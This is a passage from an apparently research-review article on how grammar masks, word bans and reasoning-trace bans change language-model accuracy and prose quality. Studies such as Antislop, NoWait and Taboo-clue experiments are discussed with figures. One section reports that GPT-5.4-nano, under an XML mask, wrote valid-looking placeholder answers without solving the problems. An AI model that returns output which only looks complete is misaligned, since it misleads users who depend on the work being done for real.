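For the smallest model in Korean, two large effects cancelled almost exactly, so a simple comparison of masked and free text would have shown almost no difference. The 19.5-point gain came mostly from making answers easier to read rather than from better decisions. Across the experiment, the mask changed 698 replies from wrong to correct, and 545 of those had no readable answer without it.

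When one of the listed tools was suitable, the mask raised accuracy for every model in both languages, but ending the reply after one line could raise it far more. In English, the one-line rule raised the largest model's accuracy from 12.9% to 66.6%, and the mask added another 5.9 points. Long free replies often mention several tools, which the scorer counted as wrong, so part of the gain may come from cutting them short.

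Janghoon Lee points out that the same confusion could affect Lee and colleagues' result. A grammar also determines where an answer ends, so their average loss of 1.6 points combines the effect of forbidding tokens with the effect of changing where the answer ends. Those effects could be larger than 1.6 points and partly cancel out.

The harm also depended on how much probability the mask removed at the first token. In an analysis that Janghoon Lee added after seeing the data, the amount removed strongly predicted the harm above about 48%, but not below that. This fits the small average loss in Lee and colleagues' experiments, where the prompts already made the required format likely. It also suggests that better samplers would help most where the model gives very little probability to the tokens the constraint allows.

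### More capable models

Three of the four closed models that Lee and colleagues tested lost no accuracy on average when the prompt asked for a format. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast also did slightly better with a JSON mask. GPT-5.4-nano did well with JSON too, but under an XML mask it wrote placeholder answers and lost 59 points in mathematics. Lee and colleagues suspect that its structured-output training focused on JSON. If so, a model that handles one format well may do poorly with another.

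Fan argues that capable models appear unaffected by a required format only because the tests are too easy for them. Anthropic's Opus 4.7 solved 96.2% of 133 problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition, when it reasoned freely and 91.0% when the prompt asked for JSON. It solved ten problems only in free text and three only in JSON. A difference that large would arise by chance about 9% of the time. On graduate-level science questions, accuracy fell by 4 points, which was also not statistically significant. The combined result was significant, but Fan decided to pool the two tests after seeing the data.

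The pattern doesn't fit Fan's own theory well. If formatting does the most harm near the limit of a model's ability, a model that solves 96% of the problems should lose very little. On a much harder set, where Opus solved 29%, JSON made almost no difference. Fan notes that there is no public mathematics benchmark on which Opus solves between 50% and 70% of the problems, the range where the theory predicts its largest losses.

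In *Quantifying the Impact of Structured Output Format on Large Language Models* (Yuan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o's scores sometimes rose and sometimes fell when it had to use a structured format. A statistical analysis designed to separate the format's effects from those of the instructions found no causal effect in 43 of 48 cases. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 was less sensitive to format than GPT-4o. Opus 4.7's loss on the AIME problems was likewise smaller with extended thinking on, at 2.3 points instead of 5.3, though a difference of that size could easily be chance.

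### Longer writing

Only one of these experiments measured the quality of open-ended prose. Lee and colleagues gave five models 500 writing tasks and asked for the results in LaTeX, without a token mask. A judge model scored the writing 5 to 16 points lower than free text. Removing the markup before judging made little difference, so the judge wasn't simply penalizing LaTeX commands.

Writing freely and converting the text to LaTeX afterwards reduced the loss to between 0.5 and 7 points. Thinking first did not reliably help and increased the loss for some models. A model can solve a mathematics problem in its thinking phase and then format the answer, but when it writes an essay, it still has to compose the text and the markup at the same time.

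## What large word bans do to prose, and what models write instead

A format such as LaTeX adds markup but leaves the model free to choose its words. A word ban forces the model to write something else wherever it would have used a banned word. How much the text suffers depends on how often that happens, how good the alternatives are, and whether the software also blocks many other words.

### Banning thousands of stock phrases

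Paech and colleagues wanted to remove "slop", the words and phrases that language models overuse. To find them, they had each model write 2,000 stories and divided the frequency of every word and phrase by its frequency in human writing. In stories by Gemma-3-12B, an open-weight Google model, the name "Elara" appeared about 85,000 times as often as in human text. The sequence "heart hammered ribs", which leaves out small words such as "against", appeared about 1,200 times as often. Models overuse many of the same words and phrases. For example, "flickered" was among the most overused words for 66 of the 67 models examined.

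The researchers then tried to suppress lists of 2,000, 4,000 and 8,000 such patterns in Gemma's stories. In their published settings, the shortest list is half single words and half phrases of two or three words. Gemma wrote 1,000 stories for each method and list, and GPT-5 graded them on spelling and grammar, formatting, coherence, consistency of tense and perspective, repetition, and overall quality.

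Without a ban, the stories scored 67.8 out of 100. A token ban for a list of 8,000 patterns, which set a bias of −100 on the banned tokens, lowered the score to 28. The stories became repetitive, misspelled and incoherent. Paech and colleagues consider token bans unusable even at 2,000 patterns.

The likely reason is that a token ban blocks a phrase at its first token, which many ordinary words and phrases share. Some of the most overused phrases begin with everyday words, such as "took deep breath", "one last time" and "something else entirely". Blocking these at the first token prevents the model from using "took", "one" and "something" anywhere in the story. The score of 28 therefore reflects a much larger ban than the list suggests, and is weak evidence of how banning only the 8,000 patterns would affect a story.

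### Waiting for the whole phrase

The Antislop sampler backtracks only after a complete pattern has appeared, so it removes only the patterns themselves. It lowers the probability of the pattern's first token at that position and draws again from the probabilities it saved the first time. Before the new draw, a filter called min-p discards every token whose probability is below a set fraction of the most likely token's. Writing then continues from the replacement, but if the draw produces the same token again, the sampler keeps the phrase and ignores it from then on to avoid looping forever.

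The side effects are local. When the model writes "voice barely above a whisper", the sampler penalizes "voice" only at that position. This also discourages "voice cracking" there, but the model can use "voice" freely in the next sentence.

At full strength, this method eliminated every pattern on the lists, and the stories scored slightly higher than those written without a ban. A smaller test with 96 prompts from another collection gave similar results. The sampler can also ban sentence patterns, and it completely removed "It's not X, it's Y" from the output of a small Qwen model. Banning the same list of 8,000 patterns ruined the stories when done with the token ban but did no measurable harm when done with the sampler, so most of the damage must have come from words that the token ban blocked by accident.

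The drawback is that the sampler slows generation. With 1,000 banned patterns, it produced 69% fewer tokens per second, so a text took about three times as long. With 8,000 patterns, it produced 96% fewer, so a text took about 25 times as long. Part of the slowdown comes from the implementation, which writes a chunk of text before checking it and discards whatever follows a violation. Paech and colleagues call these worst-case figures, since few users would need such a long list.

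The sampler's soft ban has an adjustable strength s. Paech and colleagues illustrate it with a user who asks for an essay on tapestry weaving when "tapestry" is on the ban list. The model begins "The art of" and gives "Tapestry" a probability of 0.99 and the next most likely token, "Mural", 0.0005. With s = 0.2, the sampler multiplies the probability of "Tapestry" by 10^(−2), which leaves 0.0099. The filter in this example then discards any token with less than a tenth of the top token's probability. "Mural" has about a twentieth, so only "Tapestry" remains and the essay keeps its subject.

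Applying the same formula at other strengths, and ignoring all other tokens, gives:

| Strength s | Reduced probability of "Tapestry" | Chance of "Tapestry" | Chance of "Mural" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.0099 | 100% | 0% |
| 0.3 | 0.00099 | 66% | 34% |
| 0.4 | 0.000099 | 17% | 83% |
| 0.5 | 0.0000099 | 0% | 100% |

The change from harmless to harmful happens within a narrow range. Paech and colleagues found the best balance at s = 0.4, which suppressed about 90% of banned patterns in ordinary stories but allowed them when the prompt required them. In the tapestry example, however, that strength would usually produce an essay about the art of mural weaving. This is probably because their test prompt required an exact phrase three times, which presumably made every alternative far less likely than "Mural" is here. A word that the subject needs is easier to suppress when the user hasn't explicitly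 asked for it.

### What the story scores leave open

An AI judge graded all of these stories, and Paech and colleagues list repeating the evaluation with human raters as future work. Most of the judge's criteria concern visible errors, such as bad spelling or a change of tense. A story could have none of these errors and still be duller or vaguer than the original.

Fiction is also an easy test of word bans. When the software blocks "Elara", the model can name its princess Nadia or Freya, and no fact depends on the choice. A medical report that can't use a drug's name can't substitute another drug's name without becoming wrong. The results therefore support banning stock phrases in stories, but they don't show that a ban of the same size would be safe in factual writing.

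Models may also replace old clichés with new ones. Antislop's published settings file calls for at least two rounds of writing and analysis, because new overused phrases emerge once the first list is banned. The second round adds them to the list, and according to the file, two rounds catch most of the problem.

### How much a ban can remove

The number of entries on a list is a poor guide to how severe a ban is. What matters is how much of the intended text it removes, and older research on machine translation measured this directly. Jon, Variš and colleagues (2023), in *Negative Lexical Constraints in Neural Machine Translation*, had a small translation model put 50 English sentences into Czech. They banned the content words of each translation and had the model translate the sentence again, with a penalty on the banned words. The table shows how quality changed as the penalty grew, measured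 by COMET, an automatic score for translations:

| Penalty | Banned words still used | COMET score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0.60 |
| 0.5 | 73% | 0.60 |
| 1 | 62% | 0.59 |
| 2 | 46% | 0.50 |
| 3 | 30% | 0.39 |

The model replaced more than a third of the words while barely lowering the score, presumably because they had good synonyms. Replacing the next third lowered it far more. Under the strictest filter, which discarded any candidate translation that contained a banned word, the score fell to 0.06. Blocking pieces of words instead of whole words did extra damage here too. The score fell to −0.34, although about the same share of banned words remained.

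A ban on the letter "e" is much harsher than a ban on a list of clichés. About 38% of the words in *The Great Gatsby* contain an "e", and in *Gatsby without the 'E'*, Balasubramanian, Gokulakrishnan and colleagues (2025) rewrote the novel without the letter. They trained a small Llama 3 model to paraphrase, masked every token containing an "e", generated ten versions of each paragraph, and kept the one closest in meaning to the original.

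The result is readable but loses details. In the novel's first sentence, the narrator recalls some advice from his father that he has been thinking about ever since. The new version begins "In my days of youth and fragility, it was my dad" and praises the father's wisdom in general, but it omits the specific advice, which the novel then quotes.

The automatic scores for this rewriting may be misleading. The Llama 3 version scored 0.71 for similarity to the original, where identical texts score 1. Deleting every "e", which turns "younger" into "youngr", scored 0.61, so the measure barely separates a paraphrase from a damaged copy. The rewritten novel also had slightly fewer grammatical mistakes than Fitzgerald's, but Balasubramanian and colleagues counted the mistakes with the same program they had used to correct them.

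The most useful comparison is between the system with and without training in paraphrase. On the first 200 paragraphs, the full system had a similarity of 0.69 and a grammar-error score of 0.9%. Without the training, similarity fell to 0.30 and the error score rose to 26%. The mask was equally strict in both cases, so much of the harm depended on how well the model could find other wording.

They also banned other sets of letters. Banning letters that make up to 3.6% of English text, the frequency of "u", changed the meaning little. Beyond that, similarity to the original fell exponentially as the banned share grew, and the text eventually became gibberish. This result and the translation scores both suggest that quality holds up while synonyms are available and then drops quickly.

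### Bans in long texts

None of these experiments applied the same token ban to texts of different lengths, so none directly measured whether the harm grows as a text gets longer. Antislop's published settings cap each story at 1,000 tokens. Paech and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4 grade stories of about 30,000 tokens, written over many turns. But that test covered only the original versions of Gemma and two other models, and versions the researchers had trained to avoid the patterns, without token bans or backtracking.

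They trained the versions of Gemma with two methods. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which is standard, uses pairs of preferred and rejected continuations. Their own method, final token preference optimization (FTPO), adjusts the model only at the token where a banned pattern would begin and keeps its other probabilities close to the original model's.

| Version of Gemma | Score on ordinary stories | Score on 30,000-token stories |
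|---|---|---|
| Original | 67.8 | 51.3 |
| FTPO, 2,000 patterns | 68.9 | 47.5 |
| FTPO, 8,000 patterns | 67.5 | 52.3 |
| DPO, 2,000 patterns | 63.0 | 36.6 |
| DPO, 8,000 patterns | 54.6 | 26.9 |

DPO with 2,000 patterns lowered scores by 7% on ordinary stories and 29% on long ones. The two tests used different judges and criteria, and training changes the model itself, which a mask does not, so these figures can't predict how a token ban would perform over 30,000 tokens. But they suggest that a test on short stories can miss much of the damage. FTPO's scores on long stories fell with the shorter ban list and rose with the longer one, so differences of a few points may be noise.

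Any direct test would also need to compare texts of the same length written with and without the ban, because length alone affects quality. In *LIFEBench* (2025), where models are told how long each text should be, quality most often peaked at 512 or 1,024 words, then declined slightly, typically by less than one point.

Bans in the prompt probably weaken as a text grows, whereas a mask applies equally to every token. *On Stable Long-Form Generation* (2026) tested models on writing up to 500 sections, some of which had to meet extra requirements. In the 500-section task, 100 sections had such a requirement, and no model got more than 40 of them right. Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 produced fewer correct sections in that task than in the 200-section one. These requirements were not word bans, but a model would have to follow an instruction to avoid a word for just as long.

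A frequency penalty, a common kind of soft ban, is designed in a way that makes it harsher as a text gets longer. It lowers a token's raw score in proportion to the number of times the token has already appeared (*LZ Penalty*, 2025). With a penalty of 0.1 per use, ten uses cut a token's odds against an unused token to 37% of what they were, and fifty uses cut them to less than 1%. A story can easily do without "flickered" after ten uses, but the penalty falls hardest on the most frequent words, which long prose needs most. "The" would typically reach fifty uses within about 1,000 words, and no synonym can replace it.

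Length also makes consistency harder. Balasubramanian and colleagues rewrote each paragraph of *The Great Gatsby* separately, and Miss Baker could become "Miss Bakar" in one paragraph and "Miss Baking" in another. They solved this by choosing a fixed replacement for each name in advance. A model that could see its earlier paragraphs might have kept the names consistent without this step, but they didn't test this.

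### Paraphrase in a guessing game

When a ban blocks a word, the model may substitute a paraphrase that keeps the meaning, such as "saucepan" for "pot". It may instead evade the ban by writing the word in a form that the software doesn't recognize. Or it may write something that is permitted but doesn't do what the user asked. Software that only checks for banned tokens would accept all three.

The party game Taboo is a good test of paraphrase because a player must describe a target word without using any of the closely related words on a list. In *Don't Say It!*, Candussio, Padovani and colleagues (2026) had two open-weight models, Gemma 3 4B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, write clues of up to 30 words for 194 Italian cards. They ran gpt-oss-20b both with and without reasoning.

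The researchers compared asking the model in the prompt to follow the rule with two ways of enforcing it. From the start, their mask blocked every token that overlapped with the beginning of a forbidden word or a related form. Their backtracking method, like Antislop, waited for a complete word and rewrote it if it matched. The table shows the share of clues that obeyed the rules of the game, with the share that gave away the target word itself in brackets.

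| Model | No ban | Ban in prompt | Mask | Backtracking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 34.0% (1.5%) | 91.2% (1.5%) | 98.5% (1.5%) | 96.4% (3.6%) |
| gpt-oss-20b, no reasoning | 24.7% (12.9%) | 72.2% (3.1%) | 82.5% (17.5%) | 82.0% (17.5%) |
| gpt-oss-20b, reasoning | 34.0% (4.1%) | 97.4% (2.1%) | 92.3% (7.7%) | 87.1% (12.4%) |

Enforcement removed nearly all the forbidden words, and most of the remaining failures were clues that contained the target word. The prompts did not tell the models to avoid that word, and gpt-oss-20b without reasoning used it in 12.9% of its clues even with no ban. Blocking the words closest in meaning to the target may have made the models more likely to choose the target itself. As a result, the reasoning version of gpt-oss-20b followed the rules of the game more often when the prompt asked it to than when software forced it to.

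Eight people then tried to guess the target words. They succeeded with 38.1% of the clues written with the banned words blocked and 23.4% of those written when the model was only asked to avoid them. Candussio and colleagues suggest that blocking the obvious words pushes a model towards precise paraphrases, while an instruction leads to cautious, vague clues.

That explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. The percentages come from 24 correct guesses out of 63 and 15 out of 64, a gap that would arise by chance about 7% of the time. Leaked answers may also explain some of the gap. Averaged over the models, about 10% of enforced clues contained the target word, compared with 2% of prompted clues. If the guessers saw leaks at those rates and always recognized them, leaks would account for about a third of the gap.

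Two models also acted as guessers. In five of six comparisons, they were more likely to have the target among their ten best guesses after an enforced clue than after a prompted one. But they did worse with clues enforced by backtracking than with clues written under no ban, also in five of six comparisons.

Human players did far better under the same rules. People guessed 85% of the targets from clues that another person had written carefully, and 95% from spontaneous clues, which the speaker could refine during play. The cards therefore still allow plenty of good descriptions, but the models are worse at finding them.

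Some clues failed even though they contained no forbidden word. Gemma, writing under enforcement, described *semolino* (semolina) as a small drop of liquid, often salty, like a tear. The clue was in fluent Italian but had nothing to do with semolina. The reasoning version of gpt-oss-20b came closer with *falegname* (carpenter), but it described woodworking instead of the person who does it. Across all their methods, Candussio and colleagues flagged 25 of 160 clues as inappropriate. About 6% of the enforced clues also drifted from Italian into another language.

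The mask blocked far more tokens than the game required. One card's forbidden phrase was the exclamation *per la miseria*, and the mask also blocked the common words *per* ("for") and *la* ("the"). That blocked 2,171 tokens, many of them unrelated to the phrase. The average was 469 tokens per card, from a vocabulary of about 262,000. Yet the model guessers did about equally well with clues produced using the mask and the backtracking method. A writer can often avoid a particular preposition for 30 words, but the collapse of Gemma's stories under token bans suggests that much longer ban lists are harder to work around in much longer texts.

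### Forbidden words in another form

In a language with many word endings, a model can easily get around a ban by changing a word's ending. Jon and colleagues also trained a version of their Czech translation model that received a list of banned words with each sentence and learned to avoid them. Of the banned words, 9% still appeared unchanged in the translations, and another 25% appeared in a different grammatical form. In one sentence about a rapper's lyrics, four of the eight banned words appeared with different endings, and a fifth, *diskusi* ("discussion"), appeared in the alternative spelling *diskuzi*.

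In another sentence, a banned word came through intact just because the model put an opening quotation mark in front of it. The mark changed how the tokenizer split the word, so the pieces no longer matched the entry on the list. When a rule bans one exact form of a word, the most likely permitted text is often the same word in another form, so this can happen without the model trying to cheat.

Evading a ban by changing a word's ending may be acceptable if the ban is only meant to vary the wording. But if a reader has marked the word as a mistranslation, it's still wrong with a different ending.

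Jon and colleagues tried to close the gap between exact and disguised returns by training the model on word stems, each of which covers many forms of a word. The gap narrowed, but mainly because more banned words reappeared unchanged. Exact returns rose from 9% to 22%, and returns in any form rose from 34% to 39%.

Large language models can also rebuild a blocked word from smaller tokens. *Most Language Models can be Poets too* (2023) reports that models sometimes wrote a continuation out of fragments even when a single token for it existed. It also found that filtering out every token containing "e" excluded the letter more reliably than training a model on books without it, since the trained model still used it occasionally. But strict filters badly damaged the models' ability to write rare words, which they have to assemble from fragments.

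A ban on a letter makes many words impossible to spell correctly. In *Approximately Aligned Decoding*, Mistral-7B had to summarize the history of artificial intelligence in at most 200 tokens without using the letter "a". When a mask enforced the ban, the model wrote of "the workings of the brn", turned the names of pioneers into nonsense, and inserted Cyrillic letters that look like Latin ones. The software did not detect a violation because a Cyrillic "а" is a different character, but a reader sees the forbidden letter. The experiment's human raters were told to count such lookalikes, along with needless accents and foreign languages, as violations of the rule's intent.

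The misspellings are another case of a mask acting too late. Once the model has begun the word "brain", the mask can block the next piece but can't remove the first. *Approximately Aligned Decoding* proposes a method that can go back and change earlier tokens. After a violation, it recalculates the probabilities of the tokens already written, excluding the text that failed. It then goes through those tokens in order and keeps each one with a probability equal to the new value divided by the old, capped at 1. It samples a replacement for the first token it rejects and continues from there. This usually keeps most of the text, while ASAp, the sampler by Park and colleagues, starts again from the beginning.

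On the same prompt, this method produced a fluent summary without the letter "a". ASAp stopped after three words, "History of Intelligence", probably because it reached the experiment's limit on computation. But the fluent summary wrongly traced expert systems, an early kind of AI program, back to "logistic models", which are a statistical tool. The model may well have needed "logical", which contains an "a", and used a substitute that made the sentence false.

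### Valid answers that answer nothing

The clearest case of a model abandoning its task under a constraint comes from a required format rather than a word ban. Lee and colleagues found that GPT-5.4-nano, a small OpenAI model, solved 88.9% of mathematics problems in free text, but its accuracy fell by 59 points when a grammar forced it to write XML. When the prompt asked for XML without a grammar mask to enforce it, accuracy fell by less than 3 points.

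Under the grammar, the model stopped doing the calculations and wrote placeholders in the answer field, such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints." With grammars other than JSON, its replies shrank from 130–200 tokens to 50–90. Enforcing LaTeX lowered its mathematics score by 29 points and enforcing Markdown lowered it by 9, but with JSON it did slightly better than in free text.

The grammar did not prevent the model from solving the problems, because it provided a field for reasoning of any length. With the same XML prompt and grammar, the older GPT-5-nano scored 86.7%, compared with 29.5% for GPT-5.4-nano. Lee and colleagues suspect that the newer model's training in structured output concentrated on JSON. If so, the mask pushed the model into a kind of text it had rarely produced in training, and it filled in the fields without working through the problems.

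This failure is harder to catch than a malformed reply, which a program can reject and request again. The placeholder was valid XML with text in every required field, so it would have passed a format check. The sudden drop in length was a warning sign, but a developer would notice it only by comparing the replies with unmasked ones or checking the answers.

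## What happens when words or languages are barred from the reasoning trace

Reasoning models often write "wait" or "hmm", recheck steps, and start on a second method after the first one has worked. These detours can add thousands of tokens to a trace, so several research groups have tried to save computation by banning the words that introduce them. Such a ban is a good test of whether blocking tokens damages reasoning, because "wait" and "however" are among the high-entropy words at which a trace can change course.

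### Banning "wait", "hmm" and "but"

The best-known attempt to bar words from the reasoning trace is NoWait, which Wang, Feng and colleagues introduced in *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency* (2025). They ran QwQ-32B, an open-weight reasoning model, 32 times on problems from the AIME mathematics competition and picked out frequent words that signal second thoughts. Their list has 17 entries, including "wait", "hmm", "but", "however", "maybe", "check" and "again". For each model, they searched the vocabulary for every token containing a listed word and removed accidental matches by hand, such as "Ohio" for "oh". They then gave the remaining tokens such low scores that the model would almost never choose them.

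The table gives accuracy on three sets of competition problems, from easiest to hardest, first without the ban and then with it. The change in output length is in brackets.

| Model | AMC 2023 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 91.3% → 95.5% (−30%) | 73.3% → 71.3% (−16%) | 66.7% → 68.0% (−31%) |
| Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus | 90.0% → 96.0% (−28%) | 70.0% → 69.3% (−26%) | 59.3% → 62.7% (−23%) |
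| Qwen3-32B | 97.5% → 96.7% (−13%) | 81.3% → 83.3% (−16%) | 66.7% → 64.4% (−14%) |

The ban shortened the output by 13% to 31%, while changes in accuracy ranged from a drop of 2.2 points to a gain of 6. (The paper lists the largest drop as 2.67 points, but its scores give 2.2.) Each AIME set has only 30 problems, and each model attempted each problem five times, so a two-point change is three answers out of 150. The ban did not clearly harm these models, but the evidence that it helped them is also weak.

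The scoring may also have favoured the ban, because Wang and colleagues counted an answer as wrong if the trace reached 32,768 tokens before it finished. A ban that shortens traces can therefore raise accuracy without improving the reasoning.

In the same study, prompting the models to skip their reasoning cut QwQ-32B's accuracy on AIME 2024 from 73.3% to 46.7% and Qwen3-32B's from 81.3% to 25.3%, though these runs also had a tighter token limit. So the models needed their traces for these problems, even if they could manage without the 17 words.

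### Where the same ban does damage

Outside mathematics, the results were worse. On graduate-level science questions, Qwen3-32B fell from 69.2% to 63.1%, while its traces became only 15% shorter. Two models that reason about images lost accuracy on all four image tests. The larger one, QvQ-72B-Preview, lost between 0.1 and 4 points. Kimi-VL-A3B-Thinking lost about 2 points on three of the tests, but on EMMA-mini, which requires reasoning over images and text together, it fell from 34.8% to 27.5%, losing about a fifth of its correct answers. The ban also shortened its output the most on EMMA-mini, by 60%.

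Accuracy scores can fail to reflect some of the damage. In one example, QvQ-72B-Preview was given a video of a laboratory demonstration and asked how a pendulum's energy changes when someone adds an item to the experiment. Without the ban, it wrote 2,119 tokens, considered several things the new item might do, and answered "keep same" on the grounds that energy is conserved. With the ban, it wrote 445 tokens describing the woman in the video, the room and the equipment, then gave the same answer. Wang and colleagues present the second trace as more straightforward, but it contains no argument for the answer.

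Distilled models, which learn to reason by imitating another model's traces, lost the most accuracy. QwQ-32B and Qwen3-32B learned mainly through reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many solutions and training rewards the ones that reach the right answer. The table shows the change in accuracy under the ban, in percentage points, for Qwen3-32B and five distilled models.

| Model | AMC 2023 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
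|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | −0.8 | +2.0 | −2.2 |
| Qwen3-14B (distilled) | −0.8 | −5.3 | −16.7 |
| Qwen3-8B (distilled) | −3.0 | −4.7 | −14.6 |
| Qwen3-4B (distilled) | +1.8 | −4.7 | −13.3 |
| Llama-Nemotron-Nano-8B (distilled) | +0.5 | −8.7 | −11.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (distilled) | −1.0 | −8.0 | −8.7 |

The ban made little difference to the distilled models on the easiest problems, but it hurt their performance more as the problems got harder. Wang and colleagues suggest that a distilled model depends on the structure of the traces it copied, and so fails to check its work without the usual cue words.

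That explanation is plausible, but the distilled models are also smaller than Qwen3-32B, and size could be the real cause. Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus is some evidence against this, because it has 14 billion parameters, like Qwen3-14B, yet gained three points on AIME 2025 under the ban. The Qwen3 losses may also look larger than they are. Before the ban, all three small Qwen3 models surprisingly outscored Qwen3-32B on AIME 2025, which suggests that their starting scores were high by chance. But the other two distilled models had no such advantage and still lost 9 and 11 points.

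### Doubt returns in other words

A model can still check its work when NoWait bans certain words from its reasoning. In one trace from Wang and colleagues, Qwen3-32B solves a pair of equations under the ban, writes "Hold on, before finalizing answer", and confirms that its solution satisfies both. It then writes "BUT hold on", where the ban evidently missed the capitalized "BUT", and looks for a missing case before solving the problem a second way under the heading "ALTERNATIVE APPROACH". The trace contains all the checking the problem needed and is much shorter than the original, which derives essentially the same algebra five times.

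In the pendulum trace, QvQ-72B-Preview even switched languages mid-sentence, writing the Chinese words for "any" and "another" and the Spanish "otros" for "other". As with the banned words that came back with new endings in translations, the most likely permitted token was the same word in a form the filter didn't cover. NoWait therefore tests an incomplete ban. Its results on the large models are good evidence that they can do without the word "wait", but much weaker evidence that they don't need second thoughts. Wang and colleagues accept that their models still reflect, and think the ban makes them do so only when there is more reason to.

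Liu, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Reasoning Through Suppression of Self-Affirmation Reflections in Large Reasoning Models*, studied which reflections a ban can safely remove. They collected a small distilled model's solutions to 500 mathematics problems and had another model label each passage of reflection. The labels were rough, matching the researchers' own in 80.6% of cases. Many passages were self-affirming, meaning they merely affirmed what the trace had already established. The distilled model gave the first word of these passages a lower probability than the first word of other reflections.

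The researchers went back to the start of a reflection and had the model continue from each of its eight most likely first words. At one reflection that did more than affirm earlier work, all eight led to more checking, so blocking "wait" would have produced a check that began with another word. At self-affirming passages, some of the eight led to a recheck and others continued the solution, so blocking "wait" there could make the model more likely to continue.

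Their method therefore forbids "wait" only where the model gives it a probability below about 0.3. This also limits how far the ban can distort the text, because the other tokens hold more than about 0.7 of the probability at that step. The method shortened outputs by 18.7%, 14.3% and 11.1% in distilled models with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters, by 9.1% in QwQ-32B and by 8.4% in Qwen3-32B, with accuracy almost unchanged.

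One of the distilled models was the same 7-billion-parameter model that lost 8 to 9 points on AIME under NoWait. The gentler method forbids one word in some places, whereas NoWait forbids 17 words everywhere, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the shorter list from the effect of the threshold. But it suggests that distilled models can tolerate a ban on "wait" if the ban doesn't apply where they are most likely to use the word.

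A model can use tokens to recheck a wrong answer and still confirm it. In one example from Liu and colleagues, the model counts the ways to arrange three mathematics books and five English books on a shelf if each subject must stay together. It calculates 6 × 3! × 5! = 4,320, rechecks the result, and declares it correct. The right answer is 1,440, because the two blocks of books can stand in only two orders, not six. When the researchers reran the model from the point where the recheck had begun, three of the four reruns skipped the recheck and restated 4,320.

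### How often a second look changes the answer

A larger study, *First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025), found that this is typical. It collected 3,427 solutions from each of eight reasoning models on five sets of mathematics problems. It used another model to mark every point where a trace reached a candidate answer, and human checkers judged 94% of a sample of these marks correct. Everything after the first candidate answer counted as reflection.

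More than 90% of the reflections left the answer unchanged, whether it was right or wrong. For most models, fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. Depending on the model, reflection took up 16.8% to 47.8% of the tokens and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 points. On hard problems, the models spent longer reaching a first answer and reflected less than on easy ones.

This supports cutting a trace off once it has an answer. Kang and colleagues did so selectively and saved 24.5% of the reasoning tokens while losing no more than 2.9% in accuracy. The same evidence is weaker support for banning "wait" throughout. If a model writes "wait" halfway through its first attempt and catches an algebra mistake, Kang and colleagues count that as part of the first attempt, but NoWait would still forbid the word.

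If NoWait only removed rechecks of finished answers, it should lower accuracy by about as much as those rechecks raise it, which is at most 3.5 points on average. The small Qwen3 models lost 13 to 17 points on AIME 2025. Rechecking may help more than average on problems that hard, and baseline scores that were high by chance may explain part of the drop, but the ban probably also interfered with the work that leads to the first answer.

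Reflection in training traces can also improve a model's first answers, a benefit that a test of finished models would miss. Kang and colleagues trained two ordinary models on traces cut off after the first, second, and up to the sixth candidate answer, keeping the total amount of training text the same. Models trained on traces with six candidate answers scored about 4 points higher than those trained on traces with one. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 points of that gain, and later corrections for only 0.3. Kang and colleagues think the extra passages expose a model to several routes through the same problem. A developer who removes these passages from a model's output may therefore lose little performance, but would lose more by training the next model on the shortened traces.

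### Keeping a trace in Chinese

Banning a language removes far more than 17 words, but the model can still express nearly everything in another language. Models trained in both English and Chinese often mix the two while reasoning. Li, Xin and colleagues (2025) found in *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning* that QwQ-32B-Preview, an early version of QwQ-32B, switched languages in 77.4% of its answers to Chinese mathematics questions, about seven times per question on average. It switched in only 0.6% of its answers to English questions.

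The switches were usually brief, and only about 4% of the tokens in the Chinese answers were in English. Many were technical terms, such as "Pythagorean identity". Others seem to have been the clearest or shortest option. When a division had no value, the model wrote the English word "undefined", a single token. The two Chinese equivalents take two tokens each, and one can also mean "meaningless" and the other "not defined yet".

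Li and colleagues then masked every English token outside mathematical notation. On 500 competition problems in Chinese, accuracy fell by 5.6 points from about 91%, a net loss of 28 problems and far more than chance would explain. Losing precise terms may be one reason. But the model also used English to interrupt its own reasoning, starting Chinese sentences with "wait a minute" or "maybe", so the mask also blocked some expressions of doubt. The researchers add that a hard mask may lower accuracy just by adding a constraint, whether or not mixing languages helps.

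The same mask raised accuracy on 118 fill-in-the-blank questions from China's college entrance examination. Li and colleagues point out that the model was already better at these questions in Chinese than in English, probably because its training data contained many such questions in Chinese. Switching to English usually helped the model, but it didn't on these questions.

The effect of single switches complicates this explanation. The researchers blocked or forced one switch at a time and let the model finish. Of 2,670 switches on the examination questions, 76% made no difference to whether the answer was right, 14% helped and 10% hurt. Individual switches therefore helped slightly more often than they hurt, even though banning all English raised accuracy on the same test. This contradiction may not be real, because the test is small and the figures include switches that the model would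 not have made unprompted. But the figures do suggest that blocking any one switch is usually harmless, and that a ban on all of them helps or hurts through a minority of the switches it blocks.

Li and colleagues tried to find those places in advance. They trained a small network to predict from the model's internal activity whether a switch would help, then blocked switches predicted to hurt and forced those predicted to help. Accuracy rose by an average of 1.6 points on the competition problems and 2.9 on the examination questions. The gains were small, with wide margins of error, but on the competition problems, blocking switches selectively clearly did better than blocking them all.

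### Choosing the script a model reasons in

Making a model reason in a language other than the user's can improve its reasoning considerably. In *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models*, Wang, Lange and colleagues (2025) tested three distilled models, with 14, 32 and 70 billion parameters, on logic puzzles in six languages. In each puzzle, the model has to identify which characters are knights, who always tell the truth, and which are knaves, who always lie. The researchers restricted the reasoning trace to one writing system but left the final answer unrestricted. They restricted writing systems rather than languages because English and French share many tokens, while Latin letters and Chinese characters share none. The table gives average accuracy across the three models.

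| Language of the puzzle | No mask | Own script only | Latin letters only | Chinese characters only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 31% | 29% | 45% | 41% |
| Hindi | 35% | 5% | 59% | 39% |
| Japanese | 32% | 33% | 53% | 31% |
| English | 83% | 82% | 82% | 57% |
| French | 70% | 71% | 71% | 51% |
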